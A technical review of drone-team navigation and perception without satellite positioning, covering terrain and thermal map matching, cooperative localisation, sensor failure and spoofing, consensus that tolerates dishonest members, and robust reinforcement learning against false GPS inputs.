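At night a thermal camera can replace an ordinary one, but the map usually comes from daytime images that look very different. *ScalLoc* (2026) matches slanted thermal views to flat satellite maps and provides a dataset of 216 day and night flights for testing such methods. Allen and Greeff (2026), in *Lights Out*, match thermal images to a labelled 3D map. The method's large errors occurred mostly where the thermal image had few clear edges, so a planner could identify risky stretches of a route beforehand.

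Terrain matching compares measured heights with a stored height map. Cruise missiles did this with radar altimeters in the 1980s. It works through cloud but needs uneven ground. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The team used it to win a German contest for autonomous flight below 25 m without satellite navigation. Their drone looked for the edges of tall objects such as houses and trees and matched them to public height data. On one forest flight of 1,256 m, this cut the average error from 53 m with odometry alone to 7 m. In a test before the contest, the researchers deliberately started the drone with a position 32 m off, and it reduced the error to about 4 m once trees came into range.

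The same method made little difference over open fields, and on two flights odometry alone was 1 or 2 m better. Even rolling farmland may be too smooth. *AgriLiRa4D* (2025), a dataset of farmland flights, notes that the ground within lidar range often looks nearly flat even where the elevation changes, and that crops swaying in the drone's downwash disturb the readings. Water is even harder. In *Terrain Perception for Agricultural UAVs in Complex Farmland via Rotating mmWave Radar* (2026), lidar failed to produce a usable height profile over water, while radar still worked. But a drone can't tell where it is over a flat surface from its height alone, and an opponent can jam radar.

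Local variations in the Earth's magnetic field can also serve as a map, even in darkness or cloud. According to the Belfer Center proposal, researchers have demonstrated magnetic navigation on full-size aircraft, but no detailed global magnetic map is publicly available.

### Using other transmitters

A drone can navigate by phone masts, television stations and communication satellites if it knows where they are and can measure their signals. Signals from the ground are harder to jam than those from navigation satellites. The Belfer Center proposal rates them as useful in cities but vulnerable to jamming and to the destruction of masts in a major conflict. It also warns that new navigation satellites in low orbits would, like GPS, be vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons.

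A team can also bring its own beacons. In *Real-Time Initialization of Unknown Anchors for UWB-aided Navigation* (2025), a drone worked out the positions of four fixed radio beacons within seconds of flight, then used them to reduce the drift in its camera-and-inertial position estimate. This avoids surveying the beacons beforehand, but any error in the drone's own position while it locates them carries over to their estimated positions.

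### Teammates as reference points

In cooperative localisation, agents measure the distances between one another, usually by timing short radio pulses, and combine these with their separate position estimates. Suppose four drones each have an independent position error of 10 m and know their relative positions exactly. Each drone then has four estimates of its position, one direct and three derived from its teammates' estimates. Averaging them halves the error, to $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ m.

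Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share. If the same displacement $c$ is added to every position $p$, every distance stays the same:

$$\lVert (p_i + c) - (p_j + c)\rVert = \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

Distances between drones determine the team's shape but not its position or orientation on the map. One drone with a trustworthy position fixes the team's position, and a second fixes its orientation.

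*Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three real drones stopped using satellite positions in flight and steered only by their positions relative to each other. They kept formation without a collision while drifting 100 m together, at up to 7 m per second. To avoid risking costly sensors, the researchers derived the relative positions from satellite data and added realistic noise. In simulation, drones without the method scattered in different directions. Keeping formation prevents collisions between the drones, but the group could still drift into a hillside.

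Drones need enough working links to determine even the shape of their formation. In two dimensions, $n$ drones need at least $2n-3$ well-chosen distances, so four drones need five of their six possible distances. If jamming breaks two of the six links, the formation can bend without changing any distance that the drones still measure. *Relative Localization of UAV Swarms in GNSS-Denied Conditions* (2025) identifies lost packets as a cause of large position errors and proposes dividing large swarms into clusters to limit them.

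A few drones with a position source independent of satellites can help locate the rest. In Park and Yoo's simulations of slow spoofing, using the team's measured distances to locate the other drones gave a median error of 0.39 m, while their satellite positions were about 10 m off. But a few references become less effective as the team grows. With only three, the error of distant drones rose from 14.5 m in a team of 16 to 37.2 m in a team of 128. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) limits where drones may fly to account for the way uncertainty spreads along a chain of them. In its simulated sea search, 14 drones finished in 221 seconds with an average error of 0.45 m.

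### Counting the same information twice

Drones that share position estimates can end up greatly understating their error. Suppose two drones each have an independent error of 10 m and know their exact relative position. Drone A merges B's estimate with its own and correctly reports an error of 7.1 m. It sends the result to B, which merges it as if it were new, although half of it came from B. B now reports 5.8 m. If B sends that back, A reports 4.5 m. After ten messages, the reported error is 0.83 m, but the real error is still about 7.3 m because neither drone has measured anything new.

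Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri (2026), in *Robust Cooperative Localization in Featureless Environments*, measured this effect with two simulated ground robots. Methods that ignored the shared history reported errors of 5 cm when the real errors were 15 to 20 cm. These methods still had the smallest real errors of the five compared, but understated errors are dangerous when other software relies on them. A planner may choose a gap that is too narrow, or the navigation filter may reject a correct fix because it seems impossibly far away.

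A common remedy, covariance intersection, merges two estimates with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$ (the squares of their errors) as

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

Because the weights in covariance intersection add up to one, merging two equally uncertain estimates leaves the reported error unchanged, however often the merge is repeated. However, the method gives too little weight to independent information. In the comparison by Khosravi and colleagues, when the robots detected each other reliably, the real error was 18.3 cm with this method and 14.0 cm with the most accurate of the overconfident methods. *CONSORT* (2026) uses covariance intersection for drones that exchange their own positions. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses it for objects that several drones track, where the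 same overconfidence can arise.

### Losing common time

Satellites also keep a team's clocks together. Under jamming, each agent falls back on its own quartz clock. If two clocks differ in rate by one part in a million, they drift apart by a microsecond every second. How soon this matters depends on the task:

- Measuring distance from the one-way travel time of a signal fails almost at once, since a microsecond corresponds to 300 m. Drones can avoid this by timing a round trip, which each can do mostly on its own clock.
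- A radio schedule in which agents take turns, with gaps of one millisecond between turns, lasts about 17 minutes. After that, teammates begin to transmit over each other. Agents that change frequency on a timetable may also miss one another.
- Merging sensor data can tolerate more. If two drones' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, they will disagree by 2 m about the position of a vehicle moving at 20 m per second. Clock drift alone would take more than a day to cause this.

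Short missions can survive the loss of satellite time if the agents' clocks agree at the start and their radios leave generous gaps between transmissions. Spoofing is more serious because a false time can shift some clocks by a large amount at once. Agents can also agree on a time by exchanging messages, but if the team splits, the two groups may end up keeping different times.

According to *Decentralized Cooperative Localization for Multi-Robot Systems with Asynchronous Sensor Fusion* (2026), most cooperative methods assume nearly simultaneous measurements across the team, which is rarely realistic without GPS. In *Decentralized and Fully Onboard*, Goudar and Schoellig (2026) let each drone update its estimate at a fixed rate, independently of the others, using the latest estimates its neighbours have sent, so the method does not need synchronized communication.

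### How accurate recent systems are

| System | Method | Conditions | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Lidar heights matched to a height map, plus odometry | Below 25 m; eight flights of 0.5 to 1.4 km over town, forest and fields | 5 to 13 m |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | Ordinary camera matched to building outlines | 97 to 116 m up; seven flights of 0.4 to 3.2 km over built-up areas | 4 to 41 m at the end of the flight, when it found a match |
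| Allen and Greeff | Thermal camera matched to a 3D map | Night; 6.5 km in all over urban and partly built-up areas | 2.2 m after correction for bias |
| Goudar and Schoellig | Camera, inertial sensors and distances between drones | Three drones under trees and inside a metal dome | Tenths of a metre, relative to teammates |

These figures are not directly comparable. The error of a few tenths of a metre is for positions within the team, while the others are for positions on a map. Allen and Greeff processed their flight data afterwards and removed a systematic offset that a drone might be unable to measure in flight. Werner and colleagues had to reconstruct the true path of their contest flights by hand, to within about 5 m. Some scoring rules also leave out the largest errors. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts any error above 50 m as drift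 and excludes those parts of the flight from the average. Under this rule, a drone that was 5 m off for nine minutes and 500 m off for one would have an average error of 5 m.

### The case for specifying whole navigation systems

In a Belfer Center proposal, Catherine Mignone argues that American military contracts should specify complete navigation architectures, instead of the sensors and algorithms they specify now, because every substitute for satellite navigation fails under some conditions. A contract would state how a system must perform without GPS, how each navigation method fails, and which method takes over when another fails. This becomes more important as drones become more autonomous, because they depend less on a remote pilot and more on their own navigation.

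The proposed architecture tries camera matching first, with a target error of about 6 m, then terrain matching with 28 m and magnetic matching with 95 m. Inertial sensors take over when none of these produces a fix. Mignone illustrates this sequence with a browser simulation called loc8. In the published run, a simulated drone flew 25 km across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud and got a fix at 41 of 44 checkpoints, 31 from terrain matching and 10 from magnetic matching.

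That run is weak evidence for the design. The simulation uses assumed success rates of 78 per cent for terrain matching and 88 per cent for magnetic matching. If the two fail independently, at least one succeeds $1 - 0.22 \times 0.12$, or about 97 per cent, of the time, so the 93 per cent in the run mostly reflects the assumptions. The result is also strange for Pratas, a low reef around a lagoon, because terrain matching should perform poorly over flat ground, according to the proposal. On a real flight over water, camera and terrain matching would probably fail together.

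Spoofing is a more basic problem, and Mignone leaves it for future work. The cascade changes method when confidence in the current one drops, but a well-made false signal may not lower that confidence. To catch one, the other methods would have to run continuously as checks on the satellite position. Even then, a slow deception can go undetected if the reference used for checking drifts. In simulations by Park and Yoo, when the reference drifted at 1 cm per second, only false shifts faster than about 4 cm per second could be detected. At that rate, an undetected error could reach about 24 m in ten minutes. Detection also collapsed when several references shared the same error, as they might if every drone carried the same outdated map.

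The German contest supports Mignone's case for judging complete systems but casts doubt on the claim that the components are mature, at least for small drones. Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 m, and the hardest part was getting reliable odometry. Werner and colleagues found that their odometry deteriorated sharply when the sensors' vibration-isolating mount failed, and that their compass was off by up to 30 degrees in places. Battery, software or hardware trouble ended their flights of more than 1 km while the drone still had a usable position estimate.

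The Belfer Center's specification deals with single machines. One for a team would also need to state how many members must carry an independent reference and which conditions could disable all those references at once. It would need a limit on clock error too, since none of the cascade's four methods supplies the time. Shepard and colleagues recommended in 2012 that larger civilian drones prove in set spoofing scenarios that they are either unaffected or able to detect the attack. A similar test for teams would have to include the same false shift for every member, because spoofing one drone at a time would miss the case in which the team's cross-checks fail.

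## Wrong sensor readings and false reports within the team

An agent that knows its own position can still be wrong about its surroundings. It may miss an object, detect one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Fog, smoke, or an opponent can cause these errors. Agents that share what they sense also pass on their errors, and a teammate that relies on a false report may have no reading of its own to check it against.

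### How cameras, lidar and radar fail

Fog scatters light, so an object's contrast against its background falls exponentially with its distance $d$ from the camera:

$$C = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $\beta$ grows with the density of the fog. Fog that halves the contrast at 50 m leaves a quarter of it at 100 m and a sixteenth at 200 m.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog and smoke affect it more than they affect any other common sensor, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). The reason is the size of the particles. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, gives fog droplets a diameter of 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Lidar's wavelength is close to the lower end of that range, so the droplets scatter its pulses strongly. Dense fog shortens lidar's range and sends light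 back from just in front of the sensor, where software may register an object. A car radar's wavelength is much longer, about 4 mm, so its waves pass the droplets almost undisturbed.

Radar has also helped robots navigate through smoke in physical tests. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a ground robot driving outdoors through dense artificial smoke. Navigation software that relied on lidar failed at once, with a position error of 12.8 m, while software that added radar kept the error to 0.55 m. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot recorded a route by lidar on a clear day and later followed it by radar through smoke so thick that the researchers could not reliably measure its true path.

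| Sensor | Darkness | Fog or smoke | Radio jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fails without added light or a thermal sensor | Loses contrast with distance | No direct effect |
| Lidar | Works | Loses range and may register false objects nearby | No direct effect |
| Radar | Works, with less detail than lidar | Works almost normally | May lose its echoes |

A team in smoke therefore depends most on radar, the only one of the three that a radio jammer can disable.

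An opponent can falsify lidar readings with lasers. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites experiments in which external lasers corrupted 99 per cent of the measured points across an 83-degree sector, or erased almost all points across 80 degrees. The effect on the vehicle depends on the software that combines the sensor data. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes one way a collision can result. If the software gives lidar the most weight, an object missing from the lidar data also disappears from the combined data, even if the camera recorded it, and the planner steers as if the way were clear.

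### Telling an attack from bad weather

Many defences compare sensors and treat an object as suspect if the lidar detects it but the camera does not. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of how mirrors can hide objects from lidar or create false ones, notes that low light and obstructed views produce the same mismatch. A vehicle that cannot distinguish an attack from these conditions may brake hard unnecessarily. An opponent can also wait for night or smoke, when sensors disagree anyway and a false reading is less noticeable.

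The duration of an error and the distance to the object are better clues to deception. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the ordinary errors of a lidar detector in simulated traffic. Most of these errors involved objects more than 50 m away and lasted only briefly. An attack meant to cause a crash has to affect a nearby object, usually for long enough to mislead the software that tracks it. Smoke makes attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary errors because it can also hide nearby objects for minutes. But smoke tends to degrade a whole region of the view, so an agent has more reason to suspect deception if it loses one nearby object while still seeing everything around it clearly.

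The two problems need different responses. An agent in smoke should rely more on radar and slow down. An agent that receives false reports from a teammate should stop using them, and slowing down will not correct the errors they cause.

### Merging what each agent senses

In shared perception, agents combine their observations into one picture. *CARNet* (2026), a system for drones, aims to overcome narrow fields of view and objects that hide one another. Two drones on opposite sides of a building can cover the streets on both sides, and each can avoid a vehicle that only the other sees.

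*CP-uniGuard* (2025) distinguishes between merging agents' raw sensor data, features (the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from the data) and finished detections, such as "vehicle at this position". Finished detections need the least bandwidth to share, which suits a team under jamming, but they leave out detail that might have settled a disagreement between agents.

Every method has to place the observations on a common map, so an agent that is wrong about its own position misplaces everything it reports. If a drone is 10 m further south than it believes, it reports every person and vehicle 10 m too far north. A teammate with a correct position reports the same person elsewhere, and the merged map shows either two people or one person in the wrong place. The displacement caused by a heading error grows with distance. A drone whose compass is off by 5 degrees misplaces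 an object 100 m away by about 9 m. With the 30-degree error that Werner and colleagues found in places, the displacement would be about 52 m.

A false position can also endanger a teammate. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* describes cases in which the spoofed drone avoids collisions, but a teammate near an obstacle is at risk because it adjusts its path to the spoofed drone's.

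Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, measured how wrong detections on one drone affect a pair. Two small quadrotors each used a camera to locate a ground robot, exchanged their positions relative to it, and tried to stay 0.9 m apart. The researchers corrupted only the second drone's detections, either by making its software mistake the ground robot for an aeroplane, so that the measurement was lost, or by adding ten false detections around the real one. They inserted the errors directly, without mounting a real attack, so the results also apply to errors with innocent causes. Four of their 16 runs show the pattern:

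| Second drone's detections | Error in spacing | Software's own estimate of its uncertainty (normal run = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 m | 1 |
| 80 per cent lost | 0.10 m | 5.6 |
| 95 per cent lost | 0.62 m | 48 |
| Ten false detections, shifted by up to 45 per cent | 0.25 m | 1.1 |

The pair coped well with lost detections until almost no detections remained, and the software's uncertainty rose long before that, which gave warning. False detections quadrupled the spacing error but barely changed the reported uncertainty. Sorting through them also slowed the drone's control loop, and in one run the software locked on to the wrong detection and the pair drifted badly. A safety rule that acts on reported uncertainty would have responded to the lost detections but not to the false ones.

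### Attacks on shared perception

Most experiments on false reports concern connected cars, which merge observations in the same ways as drones. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studied a compromised car that misreports a real vehicle's position by no more than half a metre in each frame. The receiving car's tracking software can mistake a run of these shifts for movement and predict that the vehicle is about to cut in.

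In simulated traffic scenes, the false reports brought the predicted path of the other vehicle within 3 m of the receiving car in 19 to 50 per cent of cases. In scenes recorded on real roads, the figure was 7 to 11 per cent. In a further driving simulation, the receiving car could react to the reports. It braked without cause on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed within a second on average. When the false reports instead showed a vehicle stopped in the car's lane as being outside it, the car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

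Existing defences caught at most 13 per cent of these attacks in the traffic scenes when set to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. Several compare all the features two cars share, but the attack changed fewer than 0.04 per cent of the locations. Zhang and colleagues built a defence that checks only objects close enough to affect driving. It caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real ones.

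Liu and colleagues tested defences against false reports that hide real objects or invent fake ones. They simulated 688 cases with three to five vehicles, one of them compromised, and false reports lasting ten frames. An earlier defence, MATE, gives each agent a single trust score based on everything it reports, so an agent that reports one vehicle falsely and twenty correctly can keep a good score. The researchers' own method, SABER, keeps a separate score for each suspicious pairing of an agent and an object. It checks the agent's report only against other agents' reports of that object, and the agent's lowest score limits its overall trust.

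| Defence | False report | Compromised agents flagged | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | One object hidden | 97% | 15% |
| MATE | One object invented | 11% | 10% |
| SABER | One object hidden | 90% | 3% |
| SABER | One object invented | 100% | 6% |

These figures are for agents that share finished detections. When agents shared features instead, SABER flagged 49 to 88 per cent of compromised agents and fewer than 2 per cent of honest ones. The lowest detection rates come from an attack that often failed to change the picture. MATE flagged more than a fifth of honest agents before any attack, which would quickly deplete a small team.

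SABER relies on evidence gathered over time from agents that observe the same objects. An attack that lasts one or two frames may end before enough evidence accumulates, and an attacker that keeps switching objects leaves less evidence about each one. If only one honest agent can observe an object and the compromised agent contradicts it, the method may be unable to tell which report is false. Having only one honest observer will be common in a search team that has spread out to cover more ground.

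### When the majority is wrong

More witnesses help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three agents examine the same spot and each detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

so a majority vote cuts the error from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that half of each detector's error comes from a cause that hits all three at once, such as smoke. The three are then wrong together 5 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases each errs independently with probability $q = 0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, which keeps its total error at 10 per cent. The majority is wrong with probability

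$$0.05 + 0.95\,(3q^2 - 2q^3) \approx 0.058$$

or about 5.8 per cent, twice as often as before. With nine agents, the independent case improves to about 0.09 per cent, but the shared cause keeps the other at 5 per cent however many agents join.

Teams whose members all run the same model are especially prone to errors with a shared cause. If the training images included few people in dark clothing at dusk, every drone is likely to miss them. Different viewpoints help with glare and obstructions but not with a gap in the training data. An opponent who captures one drone can also study the detector that all the others use. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about cars that share features, since a compromised car carries its own copy of the common model.

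Mixing models, the obvious remedy, doesn't stop every attack. In the same study, false reports from one car succeeded 73 per cent of the time against a car with the same type of model and 88 per cent against a car with a different type. The system translated both models' features into a common format, which preserved the false position. Different models can therefore reduce errors that arise separately in each agent's detector, but they don't protect against a false report that every agent accepts. Neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues measured how often identical detectors in different places make the same mistake, a figure required for the voting calculation.

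Voting also conflicts with the purpose of shared perception. If one drone can see behind a building and two cannot, a simple majority vote would reject the first drone's correct report of a vehicle there. A sensible system counts only the votes of agents that had the spot in view, but that may leave just one vote.

### Agreeing on a number despite a dishonest member

Under the ordinary consensus procedure, in which agents keep averaging their neighbours' values, one member that never changes its value can pull the whole team to any altitude or heading. The member need not be hostile, since a stuck sensor has the same effect. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a defence that needs no knowledge of who is at fault. The designer chooses $F$, the number of bad neighbours that each agent should be able to tolerate. At every step,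 each agent

1. sorts the values it has received from its neighbours;
2. discards the $F$ highest of those above its own value and the $F$ lowest of those below it, or all of them on a side where there are fewer than $F$;
3. averages the remaining values with its own.

For example, suppose four honest drones start with preferred altitudes of 100, 110, 120 and 130 m, and a fifth always reports 1,000 m. With $F = 1$, the drone at 120 m discards 1,000 and 100, averages 110, 120 and 130, and stays at 120 m. The honest drones always stay within their starting range of 100 to 130 m, whatever the fifth reports. However, they may not settle on their average of 115 m, because the rule also discards honest values.

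Staying in a safe range does not guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. Removing any four agents would not split the network. But if all agents in one group start at one value, all agents in the other start at a different value, and $F = 2$, every agent discards both values from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though all eight agents are honest.

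The team's network needs a property called robustness, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. A network is $(2F+1)$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives values directly from at least $2F+1$ agents outside its group. That agent can discard $F$ of these values, and another $F$ can be false, but at least one honest outside value still remains to draw the group towards the rest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that the honest agents reach agreement if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and none of them has more than $F$ bad neighbours.

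For one bad member, the required number is three. A fully connected team of five passes, because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members and each of them hears from at least three agents outside. The team still passes after losing one link. Now call the drones A to E and remove the links A–B and C–D, which share no endpoint. If A and C form one group and B, D and E the other, nobody hears from more than two agents outside its group, and the team fails the test. (Losing two links at the same drone fails too, since that drone then hears from only two others.)

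Shared broadcasts are safer than separately addressed messages. Suppose that drones A and C hold 100 m, B and D hold 150 m, and E is dishonest. If E reports 100 m to A and C but 150 m to B and D, each honest drone discards the one differing value it receives, and the team stays split permanently. If E has to broadcast the same value to everyone, the honest drones still agree, because this network meets the weaker condition that LeBlanc and colleagues proved is enough in that case.

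### How jamming weakens the defence

Jamming removes the links on which this protection depends. Place five drones in a line, 400 m apart, with the same radios and jammer as in the earlier example of four, so that their usable range is a tenth of the jammer's distance. With $F = 1$, the protection changes as follows:

| Jammer's distance | Links left, of ten | Effect of one dishonest member |
|---|---|---|
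| Over 16 km | 10 | It cannot prevent agreement |
| 12 to 16 km | 9 | It cannot prevent agreement |
| 8 to 12 km | 7 | It can keep the team split by sending different values to different members |
| 4 to 8 km | 4 | Agreement can fail even if every member is honest |
| Under 4 km | 0 | No agreement is possible |

Ordinary averaging would work until the jammer came within 4 km, but the full guarantee against a dishonest member ends at 12 km, when most links still work and the team may look healthy. Between 4 and 8 km, the designer must choose between having the drones discard extreme values, which may mean they never agree, and having them stop, which lets one false value pull them anywhere. Jamming and deception together therefore help an opponent more than the sum of their separate effects, and a test that applies them separately will miss this.

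A team with more members and links can tolerate more bad members. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* starts with a fully connected team of five and preserves its robustness by linking each new member to four existing ones. For two bad members ($F=2$), the $(2F+1)$ test requires at least nine agents, and a team of nine can pass with one link missing. The test is stricter than necessary, since a fully connected team of seven, which is too small to pass, can also tolerate two bad members.

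A moving team cannot easily check whether it is still protected. According to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), no fast general method is known for verifying robustness. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) replaces the test with a minimum number of neighbours, which is much easier to compute. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) criticises most research for assuming a dense enough network. Some researchers now study misbehaving agents together with an opponent that blocks links, as in *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025).

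### Planning without untrusted agents

Discarding extreme values limits the damage from a dishonest agent, but the agent stays in the team and can still accept tasks without doing them. A trust-aware planner tries to identify such agents and plan without them. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated fleet of 35 honest vehicles carrying passengers in central San Francisco. The pattern of demand was based on real taxi records, and each run covered two days. Dishonest vehicles reported false positions near waiting passengers, received the jobs and never carried them out.

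A single dishonest vehicle was enough to make unserved requests pile up without limit. It could repeat the deception every minute, and each time an honest vehicle might lose a job it was about to complete. Planning further ahead could make matters worse, because one of the planners tests possible assignments by simulating the next several minutes, and the simulation included the dishonest vehicle as if it would do its share.

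The defence combines two sources of evidence. The first is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a vehicle's reported position matches an independent reference. The researchers calibrated it on satellite-navigation data recorded during real spoofing of drones and ground vehicles. About a quarter of genuine readings fall below the threshold for removal, so the monitor averages 67 one-minute readings before judging a vehicle. The second is the vehicle's behaviour. A vehicle gains trust when it picks up a passenger and loses trust when a request it should have served expires or passes to another vehicle. Bad evidence from either source is enough to remove a vehicle. Vehicles with unclear evidence stay in service as suspects.

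Position evidence exposed large lies sooner, and conduct eventually exposed vehicles that lied by small distances. Using both left the fewest dishonest vehicles in service and gave the lowest penalty for delays and cancellations. With a planning horizon of ten minutes, the fleet could remain unstable even with the monitor running and dishonest vehicles removed, because a backlog had built up before detection. A horizon of 20 minutes led to stable operation. With 49 honest vehicles, one dishonest one and a horizon of 30 minutes, planning ahead regained its advantage over simple assignment.

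Wrongly removing an honest vehicle is a serious error because the fleet has few to spare and removal in this system is permanent. The smallest fleet in the researchers' stable baseline had 35 vehicles, so a single removal would take a fleet of that size below the minimum. In the simulations, the combined monitor rarely made this error, and a monitor that used conduct alone never did, though it was slower to act.

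Both sources of evidence would be weaker under jamming. The simulation used each vehicle's true position as the independent reference, but a team without trustworthy satellite signals does not have that information. Francos and colleagues also acknowledge that communication loss and hardware faults can look like misconduct. An honest drone that never receives its orders misses its tasks just as a dishonest one would, and a monitor that expels it helps the jammer by removing an honest team member. The researchers suggest milder responses, such as temporary quarantine, lower priority for new tasks, or readmission when better evidence arrives.

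## Learned policies under corrupted or missing inputs

The teams described so far mostly follow hand-written procedures, such as averaging or bidding. In many newer designs, each agent acts on a learned policy, usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into an action. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and is updated to earn more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together in one simulation, often for a shared reward.

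Most of these teams use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. It can use the state of the whole team because the simulator tracks the position of everything. After training, the agents run without the critic, and each acts on its own sensor readings and any messages it receives. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) describes drones trained this way, with links that worked only above a set signal quality. They covered about 12 per cent more targets than drones trained with MAPPO, a standard method.

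Training shapes a network's output only for inputs similar to those used in training. Suppose a drone holds its speed when it measures the gap ahead as shorter than 150 m and speeds up when the measurement is longer. A 50 m error may not change its action when the true gap is 300 m, but a 1 m error can when the true gap is 150 m. The wrong action then leads to situations that were rare in training, where the next action is also less reliable. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that network units that stopped responding during training can also become active when the inputs change, adding errors to the output.

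Missing inputs cause problems because the network still needs a number for every input. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) models lossy links by replacing each lost message with a zero. If that input normally holds a teammate's position relative to the agent, a zero means the teammate is in the same place as the agent.

### Training delivery drones on false positions

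Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, trained simulated delivery drones to keep apart when their GPS positions are wrong. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position and relies on the positions that others broadcast, so GPS errors can corrupt its data on every drone, including itself. The drones cannot leave their two routes, which are about 10 km long, cross once and later merge. Once a second, each drone speeds up or slows down by 2.57 m/s or keeps its speed, based on its own state and that of up to five others within 500 m. The reward falls as drones get closer, and falls much further for a near-collision, which the researchers define as a gap of 100 m or less. The simulator computes the reward from the drones' true positions, even when their GPS positions are wrong.

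At each step a drone gets the true picture with probability $1-R$ and a false one with probability $R$. The false picture is

$$\tilde S = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

where $S$ is the list of true numbers, $\kappa$ is the largest error allowed in each, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The sign shows whether raising a number would raise or lower the estimate. The simulated adversary moves every number as far as its bound allows in the direction that lowers it. The bounds include 60 m in each horizontal direction, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Sixty metres is the top of the range of errors that reflections from buildings cause in cities. If two drones' positions shift in opposite directions along the line between them, the gap is wrong by 120 m, which is more than the near-collision distance.

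The formula replaces a search for the worst case at every training step. It is an approximation, and the researchers prove that its error grows with the square of the bounds, so it is most reliable for small shifts. It also picks the picture that the critic rates worst, in effect the most alarming one. It does not select for pictures that make a dangerous gap look safe, though these could do more harm.

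Training had two phases. The researchers first trained an ordinary policy on true pictures and froze a copy. They then trained a second policy on a mixture of true and false pictures, with $R$ between 0 and 0.5, and added two penalties:

- The invariance penalty grows when the policy's choices on a false picture differ from its choices on the true one.
- The anchoring penalty grows when its choices on true pictures drift away from those of the frozen copy.

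Both penalties are needed. With invariance alone, near-collisions were common even when every position was correct, perhaps because a policy can satisfy that penalty by hardly reacting to anything. With anchoring alone, the drones flew well at low corruption but got sharply worse above about $R = 0.5$.

Zongo and colleagues averaged the results over 100 simulated episodes per setting:

| | Ordinary training | Training on false positions |
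|---|---|---|
| Highest $R$ with almost no near-collisions | about 0.25 | about 0.35 |
| Near-collisions per episode at $R = 0.95$ | about 18 | about 5 |

In normal flight, with true positions, the policy with extra training was about as safe as the ordinary one. The ordinary policy already worked adequately when a quarter of the pictures were false, and the extra training raised that threshold only modestly. The gain is much larger under heavy corruption, though five near-collisions per episode is far from safe.

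The main weakness is that each step's corruption is independent of the last. At $R = 0.35$, a given run of ten seconds is false throughout only about once in 36,000 times, so a drone soon gets a true picture and can correct its speed. Real spoofing can persist for minutes. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. (Since an equal shift leaves the gaps between drones intact, the danger to separation comes when spoofing captures some drones and misses others.)

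They name two other limits. Their only comparison is with an ordinary policy, so the experiment cannot show whether worst-case shifts work better than random noise in training. The simulation also delivers every broadcast without delay or loss, although an opponent who interferes with GPS may well interfere with the broadcasts too.

### How loose the guarantee is

The study also proves a limit on the average reward that a drone can lose to corruption:

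$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and at 0.99 a reward counts 1 per cent less for each step of delay. $Q_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude the total reward can reach. The invariance penalty measures how much false pictures change the drone's choices, and $B$ is a cap on its average before weighting.

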